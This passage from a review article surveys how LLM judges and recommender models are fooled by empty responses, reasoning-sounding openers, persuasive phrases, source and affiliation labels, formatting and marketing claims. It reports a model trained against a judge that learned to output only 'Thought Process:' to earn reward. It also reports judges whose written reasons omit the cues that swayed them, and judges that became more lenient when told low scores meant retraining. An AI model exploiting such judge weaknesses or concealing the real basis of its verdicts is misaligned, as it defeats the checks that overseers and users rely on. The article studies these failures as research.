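| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 80.6% |
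| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0% | 15.2% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 12.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 12.4% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 6.0% |

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Some individual results were worse than the averages. On GSM8K, o1 marked "Let's solve this problem step by step." as correct 37.3% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 53.6% of the time.

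The openers plausibly fooled GPT-4o by sounding like reasoning. The "step by step" sentence beat a blank space on all five question sets, by 11 to 18 percentage points. But for Llama 3 70B the blank space did at least as well as any of the openers on every set, and for Claude Sonnet 4 it did better than all of them on MATH and AIME. The wording can't be the main cause for those two judges, because they also passed a response with no words in it.

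Zhao and colleagues suggest that large models sometimes solve the question themselves and then compare their own solution, instead of the response, with the reference. They saw Claude Sonnet 4 do this occasionally. If this causes the false positives, removing the question from the prompt should reduce them. It did for Qwen2.5 72B, whose false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and its open-ended questions are the kind a judge most often needs to see.

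Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts was unreliable. It halved the rate for Llama 3 8B on MATH, from 85.6% to 42.5%, but raised the rate for Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%.

As with the stuffed search passages, agreement with people on ordinary text did not reveal which models were easy to fool. On 500 real answers, Qwen2.5 72B agreed with human markers more closely than Qwen2.5 7B did (a kappa of 0.88 against 0.80), but it was far easier to fool with an empty response.

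### When the judge supplies the reward

Zhao and colleagues found the problem by accident. They were training Qwen2.5 7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5 72B as the judge, when the responses suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). After training, they gave the model 5,000 other questions. For 94% of them, its entire response was "Thought Process:", and most of the rest were variants of "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

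This trick emerged from training without anyone designing it. A model in training produces varied responses, and some happen to stop after the opener. If the judge passes those more often than it passes real attempts at hard questions, each round of training makes them more common. Eventually the model produces little else and still earns a very high reward.

*Checking the Checkers* describes a failure that is harder to notice than a complete collapse. A model was trained against a judge that scored each step of its reasoning, and its responses still looked like solutions. When researchers rephrased those responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, so that part of the gain had come from the wording.

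To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues added counterexamples to its training data. They took 20,000 questions, had GPT-4o mini write a solution to each, kept only the first sentence and labelled it NO. In a typical example, that sentence was only a statement that the solver needed to find the mode, median and average. They combined these examples with 160,000 ordinary marked answers and trained two judges on the whole set, making sure it contained none of the ten test responses.

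The smaller judge, built on Qwen2.5 7B, passed 0.1% of the empty responses on average, and its worst rate for any response on any question set was 2.9%. It still had a kappa of 0.90 with human markers. An earlier judge, trained from the same model on only the 160,000 ordinary answers, had an average of 1.1% and a worst rate of 11.5%. The untrained model, given a different prompt, had an average of 12.6% and a worst rate of 31.0%. Most of the improvement in the average therefore came before the counterexamples were added, and they mainly removed the worst remaining cases.

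Zhao and colleagues tested the repaired judges on a fixed list of responses and did not report using either in a new training run. Training is a harder test because the model keeps trying new wording and is rewarded for whatever the judge accepts. *Checking the Checkers* cites another experiment, in which researchers searched judges' own likely outputs for weak points and found tokens that produced false positive rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. The review calls this an upper bound. More realistic additions produced rates of 27.5% to 58% on judges built from Llama models and at most 23% on those built from Qwen and Gemma.

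### Persuasive phrases on wrong solutions

A student is more likely to hand in a wrong solution with a plea attached than to hand in only a colon. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics tests and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors. They then added a persuasive phrase to each solution and had 14 models score the solutions from 0 to 5. The mathematics stayed the same, which makes this a paired test.

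They tried seven techniques. Their main results cover four of the 14 judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. With six tests per judge, there are 24 cases for each technique. The averages below are calculated from all 24, including those in which the score fell.

| Technique | What the phrase claims | Cases with a higher score | Average change, four judges | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
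|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The judge has approved such reasoning before | 22 of 24 | +3.2% | +4.9% | +1.7% |
| Reciprocity | The writer worked hard and trusts the mark to reflect it | 23 of 24 | +2.2% | +2.6% | +1.6% |
| Identity | A model that values logic will naturally agree | 20 of 24 | +1.8% | +4.6% | about 0 |
| Authority | A mathematics expert has validated the solution | 18 of 24 | +1.5% | +4.6% | −1.0% |
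| Flattery | The judge is expert enough to see the reasoning | 16 of 24 | +0.4% | +0.5% | −1.1% |
| Majority | About 93% of people agree with the solution | 11 of 24 | −0.7% | +0.6% | −4.5% |
| Pity | The solution has limits but took great effort | 7 of 24 | −1.0% | −1.2% | −1.8% |

Hwang and colleagues average only the cases where the score rose, so every technique in their summary shows a gain, even pity, which usually lowered scores. The effects are small with or without this selection. The largest rise from a single technique was 8.0%, which took GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score on one test from 3.88 to 4.19. Combining techniques had a larger effect, and consistency and identity together raised one of Qwen 2.5 14B's averages by 10.6%. A tenth or a third of a point won't make most wrong solutions pass, but it could matter near a pass mark or in a close ranking.

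The scores before any persuasion are more troubling. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave these faulty solutions an average of about 4.1 out of 5, and GPT-4o about 3.0. Some of those marks may be fair partial credit, since many of the solutions had a sensible method with one error.

Of these four judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the highest starting scores, and its scores also rose the most, by 2.4% on average across all seven techniques. Qwen 2.5 14B came second on both measures and Qwen 2.5 72B third. GPT-4o was the strictest, and its scores fell by 0.7% on average. Four judges are too few to establish a rule, but the order fits the idea that lenient judges are easier to persuade.

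Hwang and colleagues got mixed results when they told the judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, to ignore attempts at persuasion and grade only the quality of the solution. The warning reduced the effect of the consistency and pity phrases, but not of the identity or reciprocity phrases. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning tended to increase the bias, because the judge included the persuasive claim in its justification. But the researchers tested both remedies on a single set of questions, where no phrase had raised this judge's scores by more than 1.8%. With so little bias to remove, a failed warning is hard to distinguish from random variation.

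### Marks lost for hedging

The pity phrase may have backfired because it included an admission that the solution "may have certain limitations". Other experiments test directly whether admitting doubt lowers the mark for a correct answer.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, took 2,000 answers to factual questions, written by GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. They made a confident version of each, with a phrase such as "I am certain", and a hedged version, with one such as "I'm not sure". Five judges compared every version with a reference answer. The table shows how often they passed GPT-4's 844 correct answers:

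| Judge | Plain | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

(The paper's main table seems to have GPT-4 Turbo's results for right and wrong answers the wrong way round. The figures here combine its separate results for the two sets of questions.)

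Every judge gave hedged answers lower marks, and GPT-4o lowered them by 19 points. Sounding confident didn't help either, and two of the judges lowered marks for it by almost 5 points. The penalty for hedging also depended on who wrote the answers. For the Bing chatbot's correct answers, GPT-4o's pass rate fell by only 6.6 points, from 88.9% to 82.3%.

Some of these phrases arguably change the answer. The hedges included "I don't know" and "seems unlikely", which together made up about 11% of the total. A judge that fails "it seems unlikely that the capital is Canberra" is arguably correct. Lee and colleagues had people edit the answers to sound natural. They also tested human markers, who were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones, which suggests that most hedges left the answer clear. But the test was small, with 100 answers and a different group of three people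 for each version.

Lee and colleagues' results for factual questions don't support their claim that prompting improved robustness. Without either prompt, Llama 3 70B passed 3.0 points fewer correct answers when they contained phrases expressing doubt. The gap grew to 4.3 points when the judge was warned that such phrases might be deceiving, and to 13.6 points when it reasoned step by step. Both prompts did help when the judge had to choose between two responses.

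The same penalty may affect job applicants. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on interview answers with the same technical content, written in either a hedged or a confident tone. The model rated 7 of the 11 confident interviews as showing at least basic competence, compared with 2 of the 11 hedged ones. With so few interviews, the size of the gap is very uncertain.

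Using marks like these as a training reward would discourage a model from admitting doubt. Going by GPT-4o's marks on GPT-4's answers, a correct answer would get the reward 92.7% of the time if stated plainly and 73.7% if hedged. A wrong answer would get it 17.9% of the time if stated plainly and 11.4% if hedged. The model would get the reward more often by leaving out doubt, even when it had good reason to be unsure.

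## Comparing answers and papers: source labels, author details and formatting

A language model judge can often check a mathematics answer against a reference, but it usually has no reference when it chooses between two explanations, stories or research papers, and people might reasonably disagree about which is better. Details such as who wrote the text, when they wrote it and how it is formatted can then more easily influence the judge's choice.

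### False labels on the same texts

Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani, in *The Silent Judge*, attached false labels to pairs of texts and asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick the better one. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit posts that explain things simply, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. Both models favoured texts labelled 2025 over those labelled 1950. They also favoured texts attributed to experts, followed by those attributed to other humans, language models and unknown sources, in that order.

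*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger study by the same lead author, used the same two collections with six judges and added labels for the age, gender, ethnicity and education of each text's author. The labels are short sentences after the two texts, such as "Response 1 was written by a human author." Each judge receives each pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time and the texts in the same order.

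Marioriyad and colleagues define the "verdict shift rate" as the share of verdicts that change with the swap, but in their tables they report how much more often the judge picks the first text when it has one label than when it has the other. If a judge picks the first text 65 times out of 100 when its date is 2025 and 35 times when its date is 1950, the shift is 30 points. At least 30 verdicts changed, and possibly more, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Random changes also tend to cancel out, so noise inflates this measure less than it would inflate a simple count of flips.

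These are the shifts for the stories, in percentage points:

| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated author |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 25 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 |

The judges also tended to favour older authors, by 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku. Changing the author's gender shifted results by between −6 and +4 points, in no consistent direction, and the results for ethnicity were similar. With only 100 pairs, shifts of that size could easily be chance. On the factual questions, four of the judges favoured human answers over machine ones by 6 or 7 points. That gap would be unconvincing for any one judge, but all four leaned the same way.

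On average, the labels mattered more for stories (about 23 points) than for factual answers (about 18). Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that judges rely more on shortcuts when the criteria are open-ended. The dates don't fit this explanation, because they usually affected the factual answers more. GPT-4o shifted by 30 points on the factual answers and 16 on the stories, and Llama shifted by 37 and 14.

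This may be because a date is useful for judging whether an explanation is out of date, but not much use for judging whether a story is good. An "expert" label is likewise more useful for judging factual answers. On the factual questions, GPT-4o favoured experts over unknown sources by 18 points, compared with 7 for humans in general. Someone who can't check the facts might sensibly do the same. It is much harder to justify favouring a story by 71 points because it is recent, or by 74 because its author is educated.

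### Explanations that leave out the label

Marioriyad and colleagues also asked the judges for a short reason with each verdict and counted how often it mentioned the label. Most judges almost never mentioned it. None of Claude 3 Haiku's 200 explanations for its verdicts on dated story pairs mentioned a date, even though the dates had changed at least 71 of its 100 choices. No judge mentioned source labels in more than 2% of its explanations.

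An auditor who reads only the judge's reasons would therefore miss most of this bias. The judge cites clarity, detail or style, and each reason may describe the text fairly. The auditor can see the problem only by comparing the two runs, in which the judge gave good reasons for preferring one story and then, after the labels were swapped, the other.

An explanation that mentions the label isn't reliable evidence of bias either. On the factual questions, Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations and Gemma in 25%, but the labels shifted their verdicts by only −3 and 0 points. An auditor who searched for such remarks would have flagged a bias that had no measurable effect on the choices. The same two judges mentioned dates in 57% and 46% of explanations, and the dates shifted their verdicts by 32 and 37 points. Telling these cases apart requires swapping the labels and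 checking whether the verdicts change.

The order of the output partly explains the gap. The prompt asks for the selected response and then a brief reason, so a judge that follows this order chooses before it explains, and its explanation can't have produced the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls the general problem "rationalization bias" and cites work in which judges preferred eloquent but less accurate answers, then justified the choice by praising the writing.

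### Telling the judge what a low score will do

Making the judge reason before its verdict does not necessarily solve this. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues added a sentence to the judge's system prompt about what would happen to the model under evaluation. In some versions, they told the judge that low scores would lead developers to retrain the model or take it out of service. The 1,520 responses ranged from clearly safe to openly harmful and were the same in every version.

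Three judges gave 18,240 verdicts, four for each response and judge. They became more lenient when told about the consequences. In the worst case, a judge's detection rate for unsafe content fell by 9.8 percentage points, which Gupta and colleagues describe as a 30% relative drop. Those figures imply a fall from roughly 33% to 23%. Most of the effects were smaller.

None of the judges' written reasoning mentioned the consequences. This is more worrying than the missing labels, because written reasoning is supposed to show how a judge reaches its verdict. It doesn't prove that the judge was trying to protect another model, since the sentence about consequences may simply have made a cautious, forgiving tone more likely. Either way, the judge misses more harmful responses, and its reasoning doesn't show why.

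A developer could easily add such a sentence by accident, for instance by explaining in the prompt that the scores decide which models to keep. Judges don't need this information to decide whether a response is harmful, so developers can leave it out without making the judgments worse.

Another option is to have a second model check the first one's reasoning and then give the final verdict. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, tried this with nine models and four biases. The results depended heavily on which model did the checking. GPT-4o was the best checker for claims of authority or popularity, while GLM-5 was best for sycophancy. Kimi K2.5 was among the hardest to bias when it judged alone, but it was poor at correcting biased reasoning by Qwen2.5 72B. A model's own resistance to a cue therefore does not reliably predict whether it will detect the cue's effect on another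 model.

### A famous laboratory on a weaker paper

Marioriyad and colleagues showed that the labels changed verdicts, but they couldn't show that the new verdicts were wrong because their pairs had no agreed winner. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in which each case has a right answer. A model has to pick the best of several options, typically five. The options are research papers, products in an online shop or job applicants, with 200 cases for each.

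The test depends on making the best option only slightly better than the others. If one option is far ahead, a capable model will find it whatever else the prompt contains, and if the options are equal, no choice is wrong. Tang and colleagues therefore give each option o a quality score S(o) and require that

0 < S(o\*) − S(oᵢ) ≤ ε

where o\* is the best option, oᵢ is any of the others and ε is the largest gap they allow. For job applicants, the score counts how many of three criteria the person meets: education, relevant experience and skills. The best applicant meets all three and the others meet two. A product in the shop similarly fails one of the shopper's requirements. For papers, the score comes from human reviewers. The best paper is an accepted one with an average above 7, while the others are borderline rejections with 5 to 6.

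The researchers then add a cue to one of the weaker options and compare the model's accuracy with and without it. The table gives the results for papers, as percentages averaged over three runs:

| Added to a weaker paper | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prestigious affiliation | 92.5 → 60.0 | 95.0 → 57.0 | 94.0 → 84.0 | 85.0 → 68.0 |
| A claim of popularity, such as 12,000 GitHub stars | 92.5 → 67.0 | 90.0 → 78.0 | 94.0 → 86.0 | 85.0 → 69.0 |
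| A command to choose this paper | 92.5 → 82.0 | 93.0 → 79.0 | 94.0 → 88.0 | 85.0 → 89.0 |
| Boasts of a breakthrough in the text | 92.5 → 92.5 | 87.0 → 84.0 | 94.0 → 92.0 | 85.0 → 89.0 |
| An irrelevant remark | 92.5 → 90.5 | 85.0 → 87.0 | 94.0 → 97.0 | 85.0 → 77.0 |

The affiliation was a short note naming an institution such as Google DeepMind or MIT. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 32.5 points and Gemini 3 Pro lost 38, according to the study's table. (The study's text instead gives 32.5 as the largest loss and assigns it to Gemini 3 Pro.) For all four models, the affiliation caused a larger loss than a prompt injection telling the model to pick the paper. Boasting in the text had almost no effect. The models seem to have discounted a paper's praise of itself but not its stated affiliation.

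The design may exaggerate the effect because only one paper in each set received an affiliation, so it stood out in a way it wouldn't on a real list where every paper names its authors. Marioriyad and colleagues avoided this by labeling both texts.

Among job applicants, a false recommendation from a chief executive lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 42 points. Gemini 3 Pro again lost the most, falling from 83.5% to 41.5%. It is debatable whether this is a surface cue, since employers do ask for references. Another cue, a rewritten background with an MIT degree and a senior job at Google, is even harder to call a surface cue, because education and experience are two of the criteria. In the shop, false claims of brand authority lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 10 points.

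A change of a few points means little when accuracy without any cue can vary much more than that. Gemini 3 Pro's no-cue accuracy on job applicants ranged from 56.5% to 91% depending on which cue the researchers planned to add later, though it should have been about the same each time. The affiliation result is more reliable because it is large and in the same direction for all four models.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the size of the quality gap matters, by giving GPT-4o job applicants who fell short of the best one on two criteria instead of one. With a one-criterion gap, a claim of authority lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, and a command to hire the weaker applicant lowered it by 23.5. With a two-criterion gap, accuracy stayed at 98% or more under every cue. These cues therefore mostly affect close calls, which makes them less of a concern for a company using a model to screen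 out hopeless applications than for a conference choosing between papers near the acceptance line.

Training a model to reason at length gave limited protection. Tang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 14B with a similarly sized version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The affiliation lowered the ordinary model's accuracy on papers from 78% to 51%, and the reasoning model's from 77% to 56%. Warning GPT-4o in the prompt to guard against bias and put quality first worked better, and cut the loss caused by a prestigious affiliation from 10 points to 3.5.

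### Author names in peer review

These results matter because some conferences already use AI reviewers. The AAAI conference, a large annual meeting on artificial intelligence, added an AI reviewer to its panels for 2026, with mixed results according to *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025). In *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, Ananya (2026) reports for Science News that peer review is in crisis and that AI might help but also has problems.

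*Prestige over merit* (2025) describes a test in which the model reviewed identical manuscripts with and without the authors' identities. Showing the identities reduced recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points. Manuscripts from low-prestige institutions received lower quality scores in every field, and women at those institutions faced a further penalty.

This 1.7-point effect is much smaller than the 38 points that Gemini 3 Pro lost, but the two figures measure different things. Tang and colleagues forced a choice between papers of similar quality, where a small influence can change which one wins. A recommendation to reject depends on whether a single manuscript crosses a threshold, and the model rarely rejected anything. The 1.7 points were about a quarter of its average rejection rate, which must therefore have been around 7%, so the rate had little room to fall. *Prestige over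 merit* also describes the broad effect of prestige on rejections as small and statistically fragile, so the evidence from quality scores is stronger.

*Justice in Judgment* (2025) reports a strong bias against authors from lower-ranked institutions, and higher ratings for senior authors and those with more publications. Some of the bias was hard to see in the final scores but showed up in "soft ratings", which account for how likely the model was to give each possible score. Bias also showed up in the written reasoning, unlike the bias that Gupta and colleagues found. The reasoning is therefore worth checking, although finding no bias there proves little. In a few cases the models instead favoured authors from under-represented groups or lower-ranked institutions, perhaps because of training meant to make them fair.

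Hiding the authors' names removes most of these cues, and many conferences already do this for human reviewers, but it doesn't remove cues in the writing. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models rewrote 60 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers 0.45 higher on average, and GPT reviewers tended to raise scores more than Claude did.

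Part of that rise comes from new interpretations of the results that some rewrites added. Most of these had no basis in the experiments, so they should have lowered the score or left it unchanged. The rewritten papers also became more alike. If authors learn that AI reviewers give higher scores to a certain kind of prose, a conference may end up with thousands of papers written that way.

### Lists, tone and length

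Most experiments on presentation start with a feature that the researchers already suspect of affecting the model's choices. *Auditing the Judge*, by Hamin Koo, Chanjoo Jung, Fangzhao Wu and Jaehyung Kim, starts with cases where people and a model chose different answers from the same pair. The researchers search these cases for features that seem to make the model more likely than people to choose an answer. Then, in cases where the model and people chose the same answer, they change one feature of an answer and check whether the model's choice changes. The work is a collaboration between Yonsei University in Seoul and Microsoft, and Jung lists it as accepted for NeurIPS 2026.

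EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) reports results from 1,830 disagreements in five public datasets. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list changed 28.6% of verdicts on average across the judges, and 39.4% of GPT-4o's. The averages for the other rewrites were 19.6% for a focus on implementation, 15.4% for a professional tone, 8.3% for technical jargon and 7.9% for a narrative structure.

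The figures for jargon and narrative are too low to mean much without a comparison, since Yagubyan's judges departed from their own majority verdict more often than that when nothing had changed. Yagubyan's pairs were closely matched, though, and verdicts are probably more stable when people and the model agree. The result for lists is well above that level of noise. After estimating the strength of each bias, the researchers could correct about 31.8% of the shifts with a statistical adjustment.

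In separate tests, changing the length of an answer reversed 36.6% of GPT-4o's verdicts. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* found that GPT-4o had almost no preference for longer or shorter answers, scoring −0.04 on a scale where zero means no preference. Llama and two Gemini models favoured longer answers, scoring between +0.24 and +0.44. Both GPT-4o results can be right despite the apparent conflict, since a judge could be sensitive to length without consistently favouring longer answers. The two studies also used different answers.

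Soumik found that formatting had a much larger effect than the order of the answers. Style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 across five judges and mostly favoured text with headings, bold type and bullet points over plain prose. Position bias was at most 0.04.

### Is a clear layout a fair reason to prefer an answer?

People often ask for lists because they can be easier to follow than a paragraph, as with six steps for resetting a router. A judge that is supposed to pick the more helpful answer should give some credit for that. A "comprehensive" list may also contain more than the original answer did, so a judge that changes its verdict could be responding to substance. For both reasons, not every such reversal is a bias.

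One test of this is whether people value the same features to the same degree. In the 1,830 cases in *Auditing the Judge*, people preferred the answer that the judge rejected. These cases show that a judge's preference for certain features can lead it away from the answer people chose. Because the researchers picked the cases for this disagreement, they aren't evidence that people dislike lists in general.

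*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, though it concerns prose style and not layout. People and an LLM judge compared stories by models that reason before writing with stories by models that don't. People preferred the reasoning models' stories 55.2% of the time, and the judge preferred them 98.3% of the time. The judge's scores were also more closely tied to surface features than people's preferences were. Across 120 stories, the correlation between sentence length and the judge's engagement score was −0.70, so stories with shorter sentences tended to score higher. The human readers often disagreed with each other, while the judge nearly always gave the same verdict, so using it in their place would apply a single preference to readers whose tastes differ.

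Soumik's range of 0.10 to 0.76 supports the same conclusion. If formatting had a definite value to readers and the judges were measuring it, their preferences should be fairly similar, so at least some of them must be giving it too much or too little weight.

Formatting can sway people too. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues tested human and model judges for the same biases, including "beauty bias", a preference for rich formatting. Agreement with people is therefore an imperfect standard, because formatting may have swayed them as well.

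Factual questions allow a cleaner test because readability can't justify choosing a wrong answer. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a set of mathematics problems in which the wrong answer has typeset equations, labelled steps and headings, while the right answer is in plain text. The wrong answer's better presentation may make it more likely to mislead someone.

Reviewers of research papers are supposed to assess both the science and how clearly the authors explain it. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) reports that changing only the presentation of papers raised AI reviewers' scores by 1.21 on average, while repeated reviews of the same paper typically varied by only 0.10 to 0.28. According to the paper, clearer writing can deserve a better review, but the AI reviewers treated better presentation as better science.

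## Product recommendations: marketing language and keywords

A shopping assistant built on a language model reads sellers' product descriptions and recommends a few of the products. Sellers therefore have a financial reason to find out which words make the model more likely to recommend their products, and marketers already know many phrases that persuade people to buy.

### Phrases added to a description

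*Bias Beware* (Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues, 2025) tested such phrases on lists of ten invented coffee machines, cameras or books. Each product had a name, a price, a star rating and a short description. The shopper asked for recommendations without giving a budget or other requirements, because in early trials a price limit made the models simply sort by price.

To add a phrase, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite one product's description and paraphrase the other nine, so that the target didn't stand out by its length or style. Six models (three sizes of Llama, Mistral Large 2, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet) then answered each request 100 times, with the products in random order. These are the results for coffee machines:

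| Technique | Example | Change in how often the model recommended the machine | Machines affected, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | "Was $39, now only $29!" | +9.5 to +37.4 points | 2 to 9 |
| Social proof | A best-seller and customer favourite | +9.8 to +20.3 points | 0 to 8 |
| Authority | Professional baristas trust it | −20.0 to +15.0 points | 0 to 3 |
| Scarcity | "Only 3 left in stock!" | −13.5 to −22.0 points | 0 to 6 |
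| Exclusivity | Only for members of a coffee club | −23.7 to −30.1 points | 6 to 10 |

The ranges cover the six models. Each model's figure averages only the machines whose rate changed by a statistically significant amount, which makes the effects look larger than they typically were. For example, Llama 405B's gain of 20.3 points from social proof is an average over three of the ten machines.

Filandrianos and colleagues were surprised that scarcity and exclusivity hurt a product's chances of being recommended, since both are known to work on people. A simple explanation for exclusivity is that the rewritten descriptions said only selected customers could buy the machine, and nothing in the request suggested that the shopper was one of them. A good shop assistant wouldn't recommend it either. The stock warning may have hurt for a similar reason, because a machine with three left could be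 sold out by the time the shopper decides.

The discount result looks less reasonable. The researchers advertised a discount, averaging 26%, without changing the actual price, and compared the effect with that of cutting the price in half. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the advertised discount raised the recommendation rate by 37.4 points across five machines, while the real cut raised it by 1.3 points across three. But the model was given only the new, lower price, with nothing to show that it was a bargain. The shopper hadn't asked for a cheap machine, and a low price may also suggest low quality.

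A blunter version of social proof, one added sentence calling the machine the most popular choice among customers, worked even better. It raised the machine's rate by 22 to 42 points and affected 6 to 10 of the ten machines. In a separate test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, social proof made up for a rating about 0.27 stars lower.

These effects persisted when the models were told to be unbiased and to consider only the product's characteristics and the shopper's request. Social proof still raised the recommendation rate of the affected machines by 13 to 38 points. Perhaps the models counted popularity as a characteristic of the product, since the instruction didn't say otherwise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended reasoning made little difference.

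The effects were weaker on real Amazon listings for laptops and dog chew toys, and fewer products changed rank. Real descriptions are several times longer, so one added phrase makes up less of the text, and many already contain sales language.

### A brand the model already knows

The coffee machines were invented, so they had no reputations. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested how models choose when one of the brands is familiar. They listed ten skincare products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. One was from a real brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each had to pick one, in English and in Chinese. The models picked the real brand in all 670 valid trials, compared with the 10% expected from random choice.

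Choosing the known brand in a tie may be reasonable. Buyers can learn something about a face cream from its brand's reputation that they can't learn from its ingredients, and many people would choose the same way. But an equally good product from an unknown brand got no recommendations at all, which is a problem for new companies.

It took very little to break the tie, though. In a head-to-head comparison with equal ratings, the unknown brand won 6.0% of the time. With a rating 0.1 stars higher, it won 64.3%. Drawing a straight line between these two points gives the advantage at which the unknown brand would win half the choices:

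0.1 × (50 − 6.0) / (64.3 − 6.0) ≈ 0.075 stars

Chu and Hou did not test 0.075 stars directly, and the average combines models that behaved very differently. With a 0.1-star advantage, the unknown brand won 92% of GPT's choices and 83% of Gemini's but only 22% of Claude's. Claude never chose the unknown brand more than 42.5% of the time at any rating advantage tested, so it has no halfway point in the tested range.

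The pattern also held for products that are easier to compare. Anker and Duracell always beat invented brands of USB cable and battery with identical specifications. The estimated halfway points were 0.13 stars for cables and 0.07 for batteries.

In a larger test that varied ratings, prices and review counts together, those specifications accounted for 82.4% of the variation in rank and the brand for only 1.2%. These shares depend on how far apart the researchers set the best and worst specifications, so they would differ in a shop full of similar products. The brand mattered most when the specifications were medium, where the real brand ranked 1.5 out of ten on average and an unknown one 5.6. With the best specifications, both came first.

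### Marketing claims against the known brand

Chu and Hou then kept the specifications identical and added a marketing claim to the unknown brand only. Without a claim, it won about 4% of head-to-head choices. The table shows how often it won with one:

| Technique | What the description claimed | Claude | GPT | Gemini | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Dermatologists helped to develop it, and a peer-reviewed trial of 120 people showed that it works | 55% | 69% | 99% | 73.3% |
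| Social proof | It has thousands of positive reviews, and 92% of users saw an improvement | 7% | 69% | 81% | 50.7% |
| Anchoring | Formulas like this usually cost two to three times as much | 0% | 34% | 3% | 12.9% |
| Scarcity | It comes in batches of 500 that often sell out within days | 0% | 32% | 1% | 11.6% |
| Loss aversion | Skin suffers lasting damage without proper care | 0% | 25% | 2% | 9.6% |

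The two techniques that look like evidence did far better than the three that only apply sales pressure. Authority had no consistent effect on the coffee machines, but those descriptions mentioned only that unnamed baristas trusted them. Chu and Hou's clinical trial claim included a sample size and a p-value. When they used the vaguer claim that dermatologists had some input into the formula, the unknown brand won only 12% to 15% of choices, depending on the model.

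Stronger claims did not always work better. The most extreme authority claim cited a Stanford laboratory, a journal article, an award and the approval of 97% of dermatologists. It raised GPT's rate from 69% to 92.5% but lowered Claude's from 55% to 8.8%. Combining the moderate authority claim with social proof also lowered Claude's rate, to 21.2%, while GPT's rose to 91.2%. Claude may discount claims that sound too good to be true. But Chu and Hou tried only one wording at each level, so something specific to the extreme version, such as the Stanford name, may have caused the drop.

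To show how much a claim is worth, Chu and Hou convert it into rating points. If f(x) is the share of choices that the unknown brand wins with a rating advantage of x, then the value of a claim that wins a share s is the x for which f(x) = s. The authority claim won 73.3% of choices. A 0.1-star advantage won 64.3% and a 0.2-star advantage won 76.7%, so the claim is worth about

0.1 + 0.1 × (73.3 − 64.3) / (76.7 − 64.3) ≈ 0.17 stars

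By the same method, the authority claim is equivalent to a price cut of about 15% or 1.9 times as many reviews. Social proof is equivalent to an extra 0.08 stars, and scarcity to an extra 0.01.

The summary figure of 0.17 stars doesn't describe the individual models well. GPT chose the unknown brand 69% of the time with the authority claim and 92% with an extra 0.1 stars, so for GPT the claim was worth less than 0.1 stars. Claude chose the brand more often with the claim than with any rating advantage, so for Claude the claim has no equivalent in stars.

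Marketing claims have less influence when one product clearly suits the shopper better than the others. That may be why false claims of brand authority did much less damage in the online shop that Tang and colleagues set up, where only one product met every requirement.

### When every rival makes the same claim

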